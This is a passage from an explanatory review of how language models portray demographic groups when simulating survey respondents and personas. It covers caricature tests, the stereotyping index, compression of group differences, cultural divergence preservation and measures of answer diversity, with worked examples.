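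The first of two remedies, aimed at misportrayal, replaced group labels with names typical of a group, such as Darnell Pierre for a Black man or Emily Miller for a White woman. The rationale is that online text more often appears with its author's name than with the author's race. For Black men and women, names often brought the answers closer to those of group members but did not close the gap, and Llama 2 was an exception for Black men. Names helped less for White men and women. The wording of the instruction changed along with the label, so the names may not account for all of the improvement. Names also can't indicate that someone is non-binary or has impaired vision, so this remedy is unavailable for two of the groups that need it most.

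The second remedy was a higher *temperature*, a setting that makes a model choose less likely words more often. At a temperature of 1.4 (the default is 1), GPT-4 began to write nonsense. Its answers then contained as many unusual words and phrases as people's but were still less varied on the other three measures.

For questions that only the models answered, the researchers compared identities with other kinds of persona, such as star signs, personality types and short invented biographies. Every model could give its widest range of answers without being assigned a race, gender, age or disability. Someone who only wants varied ideas for testing a product can therefore leave out identity labels. This also avoids greetings such as "Hey girl!", which GPT-4 wrote when told to answer as a Black woman.

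Later studies suggest that flattening persists in models newer than those from 2023. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), models wrote metaphors as personas with the same backgrounds as human writers. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached 75.3 percent of the human writers' diversity. Raising the temperature again increased variety but reduced fluency. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that, without a persona, GPT-5.6 Sol's first ideas were less varied than those of the older GPT-4o (4.22 against 8.71 on the study's scale). Everyday personas restored most of the missing variety. Both studies concern creative tasks, not opinions or experiences of identity, and neither tests whether a model sounds like an insider or an outsider. The main evidence on that question still comes from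 the 2023 models.

### Detecting caricature without human answers

Recruiting 200 people per group is expensive. Cheng and colleagues designed CoMPosT, a cheaper test for *caricature* that needs only the model's own texts. A caricature is a portrayal that singles a group out and exaggerates the traits associated with it. One step of the test checks whether the texts single the group out, and another checks whether they exaggerate those traits.

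The first step measures *individuation*, or whether the persona's texts differ recognisably from a default. GPT-4 writes 100 texts on a topic as a particular persona, such as a Hispanic person, and 100 on the same topic as "a person". A classifier, a program that learns to sort items into categories, trains on 160 of the 200 texts and predicts whether each of the other 40 came from the persona or the default. If it is right only half the time, the persona has made no detectable difference, and there is no caricature.

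The second step measures *exaggeration*. It requires two reference sets, one written as the persona with no topic given and the other on the topic with no particular persona. The researchers find the words that distinguish the two sets and average the embeddings of the sentences containing them. Subtracting the topic average from the persona average gives an axis that runs from topic to persona. They then calculate how closely each text lines up with this axis and rescale the result:

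exaggeration = (s − s_topic) / (s_persona − s_topic)

Here s is the average alignment of the texts under test, and the other two terms are the averages for the reference sets. If the topic-only texts score −0.2, the persona-only texts 0.6 and the persona's texts on the topic 0.2, the exaggeration is 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. The persona's answers on the topic then score halfway between the topic-only texts and the model's stock portrayal of the group.

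Measuring individuation alone would flag legitimate differences, such as those between liberals and conservatives on abortion. Measuring exaggeration alone could give scores to texts that are indistinguishable from the default, for which a shift along the axis means little. The individuation step ruled out almost nothing. When GPT-4 answered interview questions, the classifier was more than 95 percent accurate for every persona, so the researchers relied on the exaggeration scores.

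In simulated forum posts, these were highest for non-binary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas. They were also higher for broad topics such as health than for specific ones, so Cheng and colleagues recommend specific questions. Their study tested GPT-4 in 2023, and today's models are very different, but *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) found similar problems for some of the same groups. Across five models, non-binary, Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas described themselves in less varied ways and with more words typical of their group.

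The main weakness of CoMPosT is that it does not use answers from real group members. The persona end of its axis is the model's own portrayal of the group, so a high score shows that an answer resembles that portrayal, but not that real members would answer differently. Non-binary people, for example, may well mention their identity when they write about health. An auditor could check this by placing real members' answers on the same axis and comparing the scores.

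A low caricature score does not prove accuracy either. When GPT-4 wrote as a woman with no topic given, one of its texts was a delighted review of a vacuum cleaner. Its "woman" texts contained other gender stereotypes too, yet they had low caricature scores. The test measures whether answers drift towards a generic portrayal of the group, and it can miss stereotypes in answers that stay on topic.

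Caricature may matter more once simulated people interact. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026) places caricatured political personas in simulated social networks and examines which parts of a persona prompt produce extreme partisans. Polarisation in such a network could then result from how the personas were written.

### Personas with disabilities

Studies of disability personas also compare models' text with human writing, though usually without a matched set of people outside the group. Bombieri and colleagues' study of social media posts used a program that scores the emotional tone of words. The program classed between 96 and 99.7 percent of the models' posts as positive, and 53 percent of the posts by disabled Reddit users as negative. GPT-4o-mini's posts contained no detectable signs of depression, even when it wrote as someone with depression.

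Forums have a selection problem, and their users were also writing for a different purpose than the models. The prompts told the models to introduce themselves, and people introducing themselves tend to be more cheerful than people seeking advice. A fairer test would give disabled participants the same instructions as the models, as Wang and colleagues did. But the difference in purpose is unlikely to explain why an introduction written as someone with depression would show no sign of it.

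Models can make the opposite error when the format changes. Bombieri and colleagues describe a study in which models including GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 filled in questionnaires as disabled people and gave answers that implied less education, lower incomes and less satisfaction with life. Some of this may be accurate, since disabled people are poorer on average. *Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations* (2026) reviews work in which models portrayed disabled people as dependent, or disability as something to fix. Checking a model's written posts therefore doesn't show that it will answer a questionnaire well.

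In *Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked ten people to question simulated people with Down syndrome. The system, Persona-L, bases its answers on documents about the condition. The ten were parents, siblings, teachers and therapists with one to 37 years' experience. None had Down syndrome, so in the earlier test's terms they were well-informed outsiders.

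They found much of the content accurate, including references to visual schedules and helping with cooking. Their main complaint was about the style. "Everything has an exclamation point. Everything is happy," said one. Others thought the answers were too long and polished, and a teacher said that few people with Down syndrome could speak in such long sentences. The stereotype was in the style more than the facts. This is the reverse of the problem with embeddings, where a difference in style can look like a difference in opinion.

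Good writing can also make stereotypes harder for reviewers to notice. In *The Impostor is Among Us* (2025), people judged AI-written descriptions of imaginary users to be clearer, more consistent and more informative than ones written by novices, but also more positive and more stereotypical.

The caregivers agreed that constant cheerfulness was a stereotype, but agreed less on other points. One thought customer service was too demanding for most people with Down syndrome and suggested more supported roles. Another objected to the belief that they can only sweep floors or pour coffee. Several complained that Persona-L offered no one over 40, which seemed to imply that people with the condition die young. One of them said that people can live into their forties and "sometimes even fifties", while another had seen pictures from 70th birthdays, which suggests that even people with long experience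 of a group can have outdated beliefs about it.

Wu and colleagues also measured agreement, though not among the caregivers. Three annotators labelled 30 sentences about Down syndrome as stereotyped or neutral and reached a *Fleiss' kappa* of 0.775. This statistic corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Of the 90 labels, 40 were "stereotype", so two labels drawn at random would match with probability (40/90)² + (50/90)², or about 0.51. A kappa of 0.775 then implies an observed agreement of about 0.89, so the annotators were unanimous on 25 sentences and split two to one on the other five. The agreement is good, but the sentences drew on lists of common myths and were probably easier to judge than a persona's answers in conversation.

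GPT-4 wrote 500 more sentences similar to these, and the researchers used the combined set to train an automatic detector. On test sentences about Down syndrome, the detector scored 99 percent on a measure that accounts for both missed stereotypes and false alarms. But only 34 of these test sentences were stereotyped, and GPT-4 probably wrote most of those too. When the researchers ran the detector on Persona-L's responses, it flagged some sentences that they considered neutral.

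## Whether the model makes groups differ too much or too little

Answers on a fixed scale are easier to score than written ones, and with enough of them an auditor can check whether simulated groups differ as much as real ones do. *Over-determination* means that group membership predicts answers more strongly in the model than among real people. *Compression* means that groups differ less in the model than among real people. A model can show both at once, which explains part of the disagreement between recent audits.

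### Eta-squared and the stereotyping index

Chen and colleagues measured over-determination with *eta-squared* (η²), the share of the variation in answers that lies between groups:

η² = between-group variation / (between-group variation + within-group variation)

Within-group variation is the average squared distance between each person's answer and their group's average. Between-group variation is the average squared distance between each person's group average and the overall average. An η² of 0 means all the groups have the same average, and an η² of 1 means a person's group fully determines their answer.

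In the first section, ten invented people rated their worry about climate change. Their two groups averaged 5 and 7, each one point from the overall average of 6, so the between-group variation is 1. Within each group, the answers were 3, 1, 0, 1 and 3 points from the group's average. The squares of these distances average 4, which is the within-group variation, so η² is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2.

The *stereotyping index* is the model's η² minus the human η². For the three invented models in the same example, it works out like this:

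| Source of the answers | Gap between group averages | Within-group variation | η² | Stereotyping index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 2 | 4 | 0.20 | |
| Model K | 2 | 0 | 1.00 | +0.80 |
| Model L | 6 | 0.4 | 0.96 | +0.76 |
| Model M | 2 | 4 | 0.20 | 0 |

Model K has exactly the right gap between groups and the highest index, while Model L has three times that gap and a slightly lower index. The index reflects the spread within groups as well as their averages. Chen and colleagues count this as an advantage, but it also means that a high index does not necessarily mean a wider gap.

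### One gap, two scores

The effect is just as strong with more realistic numbers. Suppose two groups of equal size average 3.2 and 2.8 on a five-point scale. Each average is 0.2 from the overall average of 3, so the between-group variation is 0.04. If the standard deviation within each group is 1.2, the within-group variation is 1.44 and η² is 0.04/1.48, or about 0.03. If a model reproduces both averages but has a standard deviation of only 0.3 within each group, the within-group variation is 0.09 and η² is 0.04/0.13, or about 0.31. The index is then +0.28, although the gap between the groups is 0.4 points in both cases.

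A model can halve the gap between group averages and still have a positive index. With averages of 3.1 and 2.9 and the same standard deviation of 0.3, η² is 0.01/0.10, or 0.10, more than three times the human value. This model compresses the difference between the groups but also over-determines their answers. An audit therefore has to report the gap, in scale points or percentage points, separately from the spread within each group.

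Chen and colleagues added a second measure because η² treats answer codes as numbers. That makes little sense for a question whose options are "most people can be trusted", "can't be too careful" and "depends". *Cramér's V* measures how strongly group and answer go together without putting the answers in any order:

V = √(χ² / (n × m))

Here n is the number of people, and m is one less than the smaller of the number of groups and the number of different answers. χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the number of people in each combination of group and answer is from the number expected if group made no difference. It is the sum, over all combinations, of the squared difference between these two numbers divided by the expected number.

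Suppose 60 of 100 people in one group favour a law, and 40 of 100 in another. If group made no difference, each group would have 50 in favour and 50 against. All four counts differ from these expected counts by 10, so χ² is 4 × 100/50 = 8, and V is √(8/200) = 0.2. If the model's groups split 90 to 10 and 10 to 90, V is 0.8.

Like η², Cramér's V doesn't measure how far apart two groups' answers are. V is 1 if everyone in one group answers 3 and everyone in the other answers 4, and it is also 1 if they answer 1 and 5. Researchers can still use it to check that a result doesn't depend on how they numbered the answers.

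### Four models and two surveys

Chen and colleagues used 10 questions from the General Social Survey, asked between 2016 and 2024, and 16 from the World Values Survey, with data from 63 countries. They drew about 100 survey participants per question and had four models answer from each participant's demographic profile.

The study's main *baseline*, a simple non-AI prediction that a simulation should beat, was a lookup table. For an American, it gave the most common answer among people with the same degree, race, sex and political views. For the international survey, it matched people by country, education and age. If fewer than 20 people matched, it used fewer of these traits. The researchers built the table from half of the survey participants and tested it on the other half.

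The next table shows the results for single-answer prompts. Accuracy is given in percentage points above or below that of the lookup table, which was right 58.9 percent of the time on the American questions and 38.8 percent on the international ones. The index is the median over many combinations of question and grouping.

| Model | Accuracy against lookup, US | Index, US | Accuracy against lookup, 63 countries | Index, 63 countries |
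|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.3 | +0.048 | −21.8 | +0.087 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −2.6 | +0.081 | −15.2 | +0.107 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −9.3 | +0.026 | −20.9 | +0.030 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −2.1 | +0.051 | −13.9 | +0.136 |

A logistic regression baseline using the same facts reached 62.2 percent on the American questions, better than any of the models. The models' deficits on the international questions look worse than they are because many of those questions have ten options and a near miss counts as a failure. The best model's guesses were off by 1.83 points on average, and the lookup table's by 1.74.

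Every index in the table is positive, and the larger model in each family has the higher index. Llama 3.1 8B has the lowest index in both surveys, but it is also the least accurate on the American questions. A low index is not evidence of quality, because a model that ignored the profile and answered at random would have an η² close to zero.

Some values were far above the medians. Political views accounted for about 10 percent of the variation in attitudes to gender roles among real people, but 60 to 69 percent in the models. For confidence in banks, they accounted for 1.5 percent among real people and up to about 67 percent in the models. The share of Americans with "a great deal" of confidence in banks ranged only from 13 to 24 percent across seven political categories, so anyone relying on the simulation would think trust in banks was far more partisan than it is.

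Exaggerated gaps between the political categories are unlikely to have produced the figure for banks on their own. An η² of 0.015 means that the variation between categories is about 0.015 times the variation within them. At an η² of 0.67, this ratio is about 2, which is more than a hundred times higher. If the model made the categories differ by 2.3 times the real amount, a typical exaggeration in this study, the variation between them would rise about fivefold. To account for the rest of the increase, the standard deviation within the categories would have to shrink to about a fifth of its real value.

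The prompt may cause much of this loss. It instructed the model to predict how "this specific person" would answer, which encourages it to give the most common answer for a profile every time. The lookup table always gives a profile's most common answer, so its predictions would also have a high stereotyping index if used as a silicon sample.

Distribution prompts, which let a model express uncertainty, had mixed effects. They lowered Llama 3.3 70B's index from 0.136 to 0.054 on the international questions but raised Sonnet's from 0.081 to 0.104 on the American ones. Llama 3.1 8B returned unusable output for 85 percent of the international questions.

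### Choosing the wrong segment

Chen and colleagues also measured the gaps between demographic segments, in a way that matches how companies use simulated customers. They calculated the share of each segment that answered at the high end of the scale, then subtracted the lowest share from the highest. In Sonnet's single answers, the median gap was 2.3 times the real one on the American questions and 2.5 times on the international ones. This is better evidence of exaggeration than the index because it measures the gap itself.

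Some of the gaps that models produce between groups hardly exist among real people. When asked whether the government or individuals should take more responsibility for providing for people, real respondents differed by less than 5 percentage points across education levels, but Sonnet's answers differed by 74. For 28 percent of the international combinations of question and grouping, Sonnet produced a difference of at least 25 points where the real one was 10 or less. For Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, the share was as high as 41 percent.

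With Sonnet, a team would pick the wrong segment 50 percent of the time in the American data and 72 percent of the time in the international data. These rates call for more caution. If two segments have shares of 24 and 23 percent, choosing the second counts as an error even though its share is only one point lower. It is also much harder to pick the top country out of 63 than the more extreme of two sexes.

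The human and simulated figures also come from samples of very different sizes. The human figures use all the available participants, 14,704 in the American data and 91,774 in the international data, while the model's figures use about 100 per question. Group averages differ more by chance in a small sample, which raises η². If k groups do not really differ, a sample of n people has an expected η² of roughly (k − 1)/(n − 1). For seven political categories and 100 people, that is 0.06, which is higher than the median American index of three of the four models. The bias is smaller for groupings with fewer categories.

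Gaps between the highest and lowest segment have the same bias. If the true share were 50 percent in each of seven segments of 14 people, the highest and lowest measured shares would still typically differ by about 36 points. Chen and colleagues ran each prompt twice, but this adds little information, because only 1 to 3 percent of the two Claude models' American answers changed between runs. Their confidence intervals don't remove the bias either, because they come from resampling the same hundred or so people.

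Chance could explain part of the typical exaggeration, but not an η² of 0.67 or a gap of 74 points where real people differ by less than 5. To estimate how much it explains, an auditor can draw many samples of 100 real participants, with the same mix of groups as the simulated sample, and calculate the same measures for each. The model exaggerates group differences only to the extent that its values exceed those from the real samples.

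### Evidence of compression

Wang, Shan and Ku (2026), in *Necessary for What?*, found the opposite error. Their data came from 1,000 members of a Pew Research Center panel, who answered 63 questions, mostly about economic inequality, and 1,513 Americans, who answered 27 questions about national identity from the International Social Survey Programme. They gave eleven models with downloadable weights up to 15 demographic facts about each person and eight of that person's answers to other questions, then calculated the probability that each model gave to each possible answer.

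The comparison covered pairs of groups whose real answers differed by at least 5 percentage points and by more than sampling error could explain, which gave 1,281 differences in the Pew data and 1,268 in the other survey. In the median model, the typical simulated difference was only 0.21 times as large as the real one. A conventional statistical model given the same facts and earlier answers recovered 0.74 of the real size in the Pew data and 0.55 in the other survey. The statistical model had the advantage of learning from other people's answers to the same question, which would not exist for a new question, but its results show that the information in the prompts allowed much larger differences.

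The errors depended on the type of question. The median model reproduced 76 percent of the Pew differences in people's circumstances, such as their savings and debts, but only 22 percent of the differences in attitudes. The statistical model reproduced 92 and 77 percent, respectively. Even among human differences of 20 points or more, the median model reproduced only 34 percent of those in attitudes, so its low score is not explained by weak human differences.

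On some questions, most models nearly erased a real difference between groups or reversed it. Black respondents were 20 points less likely than White respondents to say that the federal government should not make it a priority to reduce economic inequality, but seven of the eleven models put the two groups within 5 points of each other. Roman Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government is not responsible for providing an adequate retirement income, but seven models placed atheists higher. Results were worst overall for religion and ethnic origin. The models reproduced differences by household income much better, at 0.71 of their real size.

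Wang, Shan and Ku also tested whether the differences came from the individual respondents or from the demographic labels. They kept each person's earlier answers but swapped in another participant's demographic profile. When they grouped the models' answers by the profile in the prompt, the median model reproduced 36 percent of the real Pew differences, compared with 12 percent when they grouped them by people's true characteristics.

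For example, people with incomes of at least $100,000 were 45 points more likely than people earning $30,000 to $50,000 to own stocks and other investments outside retirement accounts. When profiles were swapped, the median model's answers differed by 51 points between the same two income labels, but by only 2 points between people who really had those incomes. Some reliance on the labels is reasonable, because the prompt told the model that the borrowed profile was its own. But the statistical model, given the same swapped profiles, reproduced 27 percent of the Pew differences when people were grouped by their true characteristics, so the earlier answers contained information that the language models did not use. Group labels can thus strongly influence a model's answers even when the resulting differences are mostly too small.

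Models also understate differences between groups when researchers ask them directly for a group's average. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) used a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated how appropriate everyday behaviours were. The survey covered 150 scenarios, each placing one of 15 behaviours, such as laughing or reading a newspaper, in one of ten situations. GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro estimated the average rating for each society. Their estimates varied between societies only 43 to 49 percent as much as the survey averages did.

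The models also had trouble identifying which societies were more permissive. For a typical scenario, the correlation between their estimates and the real averages was between 0.23 and 0.33. They did better on kissing and flirting than on talking or reading a newspaper, perhaps because people write more about cultural differences in behaviour that some consider vulgar. Asking in the local language helped a little, but every model still made the societies too similar.

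A careful forecaster who is unsure would make estimates that differ less than the real values do. If estimates correlate with the truth at r, their average squared error is smallest when their spread is r times the real spread. GPT-5's estimates for the 90 societies had a correlation of 0.27, so the best spread would have been about 27 percent of the real one, but theirs was 49 percent. The estimates differed too little to reflect the real variation among the societies, but more than their accuracy justified. Stretching them to match the real spread would make the individual errors larger.

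### Both errors in one study

*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) found that models exaggerate the differences between groups on some topics and understate them on others, which makes the error harder to correct than if it always went in one direction. The study compared three leading models with ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada, on health, employment, crime, politics, technology use, education and values. It grouped people by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment.

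The models rarely got right which groups differed most. They also distorted groups in different ways, and two models could misrepresent the same group differently on the same question. On some questions, they erased differences in people's access to services and other lived experience, while enlarging differences by education, sex and race or ethnicity. This seems to conflict with Wang, Shan and Ku's finding that differences in circumstances survive better than differences in attitudes, possibly because owning stocks is closely tied to income, which was in the prompt, whereas a persona's demographic facts may do little to predict whether someone can get a doctor's appointment.

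The models' answers for specific groups were less accurate than giving every group the survey's average answer, even though that erases all differences between groups. This doesn't prove that the models' group differences were worthless. Model M gets the differences between groups right, but it would also be less accurate than the survey average because every answer is two points too low.

Across all questions, Ratto found lower accuracy for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. *Fairness in LLM-Generated Surveys* (2025) reports a similar pattern for education in Chile and, much more weakly, in the United States. That study scaled the language model's accuracy by a statistical model's accuracy for the same group, so the pattern is not just due to some groups being harder to predict.

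### Cultural Divergence Preservation

A common way to evaluate a simulation is to measure the distance between each group's simulated and real response distributions, then average the distances. Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, showed that this average can miss almost all of the compression of differences between countries. They proposed a measure that compares countries with each other instead.

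For each question, they average the response distributions of all the countries, giving each country equal weight. They then measure how far each country lies from this average with the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, the 0-to-1 distance score from the first section. For distributions p and r with midpoint m = (p + r)/2, it is

D(p, r) = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ r log₂(r/m)

with each sum running over the possible answers. Averaging these distances over all countries and questions gives the *cultural divergence* (CD), and *cultural divergence preservation* (CDP) is

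CDP = CD of the simulated answers / CD of the human answers

A CDP of 100 percent means that simulated countries diverge as much as real ones. Lower values indicate compression, and higher values indicate exaggeration.

Suppose that 70 percent of people in one country and 30 percent in another say yes to a question. The average is 50 percent, and each country's divergence from it is about 0.030. If a model gives 60 and 40 percent, each divergence is about 0.0073, so CDP is about 24 percent. Halving the gap removes about three quarters of the divergence because divergence grows roughly with the square of the gap. A CDP of 25 percent therefore means that the gap is about half its real size, which is much less severe than a gap at 25 percent of its real size.

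To test the measure, Chae and colleagues took real answers from six countries in the World Values Survey and moved each country's distribution one fifth of the way towards the average. CDP fell to 62 percent, but the distance between the altered and original distributions was only about 0.5 percent of the typical distance between language models' answers and people's. Even when they gave all six countries the same distribution, the distance was just 9.3 percent of the typical distance, and in a personality survey with three countries it was 2.3 percent.

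The distance score barely changes because models make much larger errors of other kinds, such as favouring the wrong answer in every country. Those errors matter more to a researcher who needs only one country's distribution. But a researcher comparing countries could choose the simulation with the best distance score and lose most of the differences between them.

This happened when Chae and colleagues compared three ways of writing personas across four models and both surveys. The most detailed personas, which included values, habits and personality, had the best Jensen–Shannon score in six of the eight combinations of model and survey. They also had the lowest CDP in all eight, between 14 and 59 percent, compared with 184 to 501 percent for prompts that named only the country.

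The detailed personas drew their traits from the same list in the same proportions for every country, so the simulated Kenyans had much the same values as the simulated Germans. This design, rather than the models, may have caused the compression. The exaggeration in the other condition probably also comes from the prompt. All 300 respondents from a country received the same instruction to answer as "an average human being" from there, so there was little to make their answers differ.

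Like η², CDP rises when variety within groups disappears. If everyone in one country answers 3 and everyone in another answers 4, each country is 0.31 from the average, ten times as far as in the example with 70 and 30 percent. A high CDP can therefore come from uniform answers within each country, even when the countries' averages are close. CDP would also stay the same if a model swapped the answers of two countries, so Chae and colleagues suggest also checking whether the model puts the countries in the right order.

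### How far the findings conflict

The studies mostly asked the models for different things:

| Study | What the model provided | Differences between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues (Sonnet 4.6) | One answer per survey participant | Median gap 2.3 to 2.5 times the real size |
| Wang, Shan and Ku | Probabilities for each participant | Median about 0.2 times the real size |
| Eriksson and colleagues | An average for each society | Less than half the real spread |
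| Chae and colleagues, country only | One answer per identical prompt | CDP 184 to 501 percent |
| Chae and colleagues, detailed personas | One answer per persona | CDP 14 to 59 percent |

When a model gives its single best guess for everyone in a group, it turns a majority into unanimity, as in the first section's example. This can exaggerate or erase differences between groups. For example, support of 60 percent in one group and 40 percent in another becomes 100 and 0, while 70 and 55 percent both become 100. This effect may explain some of the variation Ratto found between topics.

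A comparison with Pew's digital twins also suggests that the form of the answer affects how much groups differ. Like Wang, Shan and Ku, the Pew researchers gave models each person's demographic profile and earlier answers, but they drew one answer per person. Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, reports that the twins tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups, and that almost all of them gave the same answer to some questions. Wang, Shan and Ku also suggest that other ways of getting answers could enlarge the small differences they found. But the two studies used different models and questions, which could also explain the different results. A better test would run the same model on the same people with both kinds of output.

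The studies also select different comparisons. Wang, Shan and Ku counted only differences that exist among real people, so a model would not be penalized for inventing one. Their count would have excluded the 74-point difference by education that Chen and colleagues found, because the real groups were less than 5 points apart. An audit that selects comparisons this way will tend to find compression, partly because chance makes some of the selected human differences look larger than they are. The statistical model's 0.74 and 0.55 suggest that this effect and ordinary caution in prediction leave most of the shortfall unexplained.

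Whether models exaggerate or shrink group differences probably also depends on the topic. Chen and colleagues' most extreme American examples involve political views, where Jeoung and colleagues also found exaggeration. In the Pew questions about inequality, however, differences by religion shrank or reversed. Political topics do not always lead to exaggeration either, since *How Large Language Models Systematically Misrepresent American Climate Opinions* (2025) reports overall compression across demographic groups on climate change, a highly political subject.

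Some of the findings therefore only seem to conflict. A model can have a positive stereotyping index and still produce gaps that are too small, and it can invent some differences while shrinking others. But median gaps of 2.3 times and 0.2 times the real size cannot both describe how models treat groups in general. Each figure applies to particular prompts, questions and ways of extracting an answer. Dividing every simulated gap by 2.3 as a correction would increase the error wherever the model had already made the gap too small.

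The studies agree more that models often get the pattern of differences wrong, which is a more basic problem. Sonnet picked the wrong top segment half the time or more, the estimates for 90 societies correlated only weakly with the real averages, and Ratto's models rarely reproduced which groups differed most. In the audit by Wang, Shan and Ku, about one in nine of the clear differences the models produced pointed the wrong way, as did almost half of the clear differences by ethnic origin. Rescaling can correct the size of a gap but not its direction.

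## How varied the answers are within a group

Both the stereotyping index and the written answers in Wang and colleagues' study suggest that simulated members of a group answer too much alike. An auditor has to examine one group at a time to find out how much of the real group's variety is missing. Several measures exist for this, but each fails to detect some problems.

### Measures for multiple-choice answers

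Suppose a question has four options, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", and the members of a group split 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent across them. The simulated members split 85, 15, 0 and 0 percent. If the options count as 1 to 4, the standard deviation is 1.00 for the people and 0.36 for the model, so the *standard deviation ratio* is 0.36. A ratio of 1 would mean that the two sets of answers are equally spread out.

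Two distributions of answers can differ greatly even when the ratio is 1. If a fifth of a group chooses each point on a five-point scale, the standard deviation is 1.41. It is also 1.41 if half the group chooses the midpoint and a quarter chooses each end.

*Entropy* measures how evenly the answers are spread over the options, without treating the options as numbers:

H = −Σ p ln p

Here p is the share of answers that each option receives. Entropy is 0 if everyone gives the same answer, and highest if all options are equally popular. It is easier to interpret as the *effective number of options*, e^H, which is the number of equally popular options that would have the same entropy. The people's entropy is 1.28, or about 3.6 options, and the model's is 0.42, or about 1.5. Entropy ignores the order of the options. A group that splits evenly between "strongly agree" and "agree" has the same entropy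 as one that splits evenly between "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree", so an auditor needs the standard deviation as well.

Another useful measure is the number of options that the model never chooses. In the example, these are the two disagreeing answers, which 30 percent of the people gave. Reweighting the simulated respondents can't fix this, because none of them disagree. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) describes this problem in an attempt to match archived simulated respondents to the published results of 63 studies. Extreme answers were often missing, so the researchers had to edit individual answers as well as reweighting. The count also depends on sample size. An option that a model chooses 1 percent of the time will be absent from 37 percent of samples of 100, so the human and simulated samples should be the same size.

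Unlike these measures, the *total variation distance* shows whether the simulated respondents favor the same options as the people. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of shares. In the example, it is (0.45 + 0.15 + 0.20 + 0.10)/2 = 0.45, so 45 of every 100 simulated respondents would have to change their answers to match the people. The table adds two more invented models.

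| Source | Shares (%) | Standard deviation | Effective options | Options never chosen | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40, 30, 20, 10 | 1.00 | 3.6 | 0 | |
| Narrow model | 85, 15, 0, 0 | 0.36 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.45 |
| Reversed model | 10, 20, 30, 40 | 1.00 | 3.6 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Random model | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 1.12 | 4.0 | 0 | 0.20 |

The reversed model has exactly the right amount of variety, but most of its simulated members disagree with a statement that most of the real group accepts.

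### A model that answers at random

The random model ignores both the question and the persona. It gives the same shares for any group on any question, so it doesn't represent any group. But its answers have the highest possible entropy, so anyone who simply preferred the more varied of two simulations would choose it over a perfect one.

The total variation distance doesn't show it either. The random model's distance from the people's answers is 0.20, much smaller than the narrow model's, although the narrow model at least gets the most popular answer right.

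Real models can also do worse than random answers. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, used 59 four-option questions about economic issues from a 2019 Pew survey. Giving every option an equal share would have produced an average distance of 0.271 from the real answers. Three *post-trained* models, which had been trained further to follow instructions, had distances between 0.372 and 0.458 when they answered as individual members of the public.

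Random answers match some groups more closely than others. In the same data, an equal split across the answer options was a distance of 0.343 from the answers of very liberal Americans but only 0.235 from those of very conservative Americans, whose opinions were more evenly divided. A model that answered at random would therefore appear to represent very conservative Americans better. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, found that the entropy of a subgroup's answers explained how well models appeared to match it.

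Simulated answers to a question should vary as much as the group's real answers do, and no more. If nearly everyone in a group agrees about something, a good simulation's answers should have low entropy.

### Measures for written answers

The simplest measure of variety in written answers is the *share of unique phrases*, the number of different phrases divided by the total number. If a phrase is two neighbouring words, "taxes are too high" and "taxes are too low" contain six phrases, of which four are different, so the share is 0.67. Longer texts score lower because they repeat more phrases. Like the Jaccard distance, the measure ignores meaning, so random words would score very well, as GPT-4's nonsense did when Wang and colleagues raised the model's temperature.

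The *mean pairwise embedding distance* compares meanings instead, by averaging the embedding distances between all pairs of answers. This average can't distinguish a few stock answers from many moderately different ones. Suppose a model gives two unrelated answers twice each. Of the six pairs, two have a distance of 0 and four have a distance of 1, so the mean is 0.67. Four different answers, each at a distance of 0.67 from the others, have the same mean.

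The *Vendi score* does distinguish them, because it estimates an effective number of different texts. The calculation starts with an n-by-n table of the similarities between n texts, where each text has a similarity of 1 to itself, and divides every entry by n. The eigenvalues of the resulting table add up to 1 and show how the variation divides among independent directions. The score is e^H, where H is the Shannon entropy of these eigenvalues, treated as shares. For the two stock answers, the eigenvalues are 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, and the score is 2. For the four different answers, they are 0.5, 0.167, 0.167 and 0.167, and the score is about 3.5.

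The Vendi score, like the mean distance, depends on the quality of the embeddings. Texts may have similar embeddings and still say different things. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), stories by post-trained models had become more alike in meaning according to embedding-based measures, but a separate test showed that they still made logically distinct claims. An auditor therefore also needs to read some of the answers, or sort them by opinion and apply the multiple-choice measures.

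### Variation between personas and between runs

A simulated group can owe its variety to differences between personas, or to each persona answering differently when a researcher runs the same prompt again. The *law of total variance* separates the two:

total variance = variance of the personas' average answers + average variance across repeated runs of one persona

Suppose that in each of two simulations, about 60 of 100 personas favour a law. In the first, the same 60 favour it on every run and the other 40 always oppose it. In the second, every persona has a 60 percent chance of favouring it on each run. If "favour" counts as 1 and "oppose" as 0, the total variance is 0.24 (0.6 × 0.4) in both, and a single round of answers would look the same. But all the variance comes from differences between personas in the first simulation, and from differences between runs in the second. If the researcher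 asks everyone again, no answers change in the first simulation, while about 48 of 100 change in the second.

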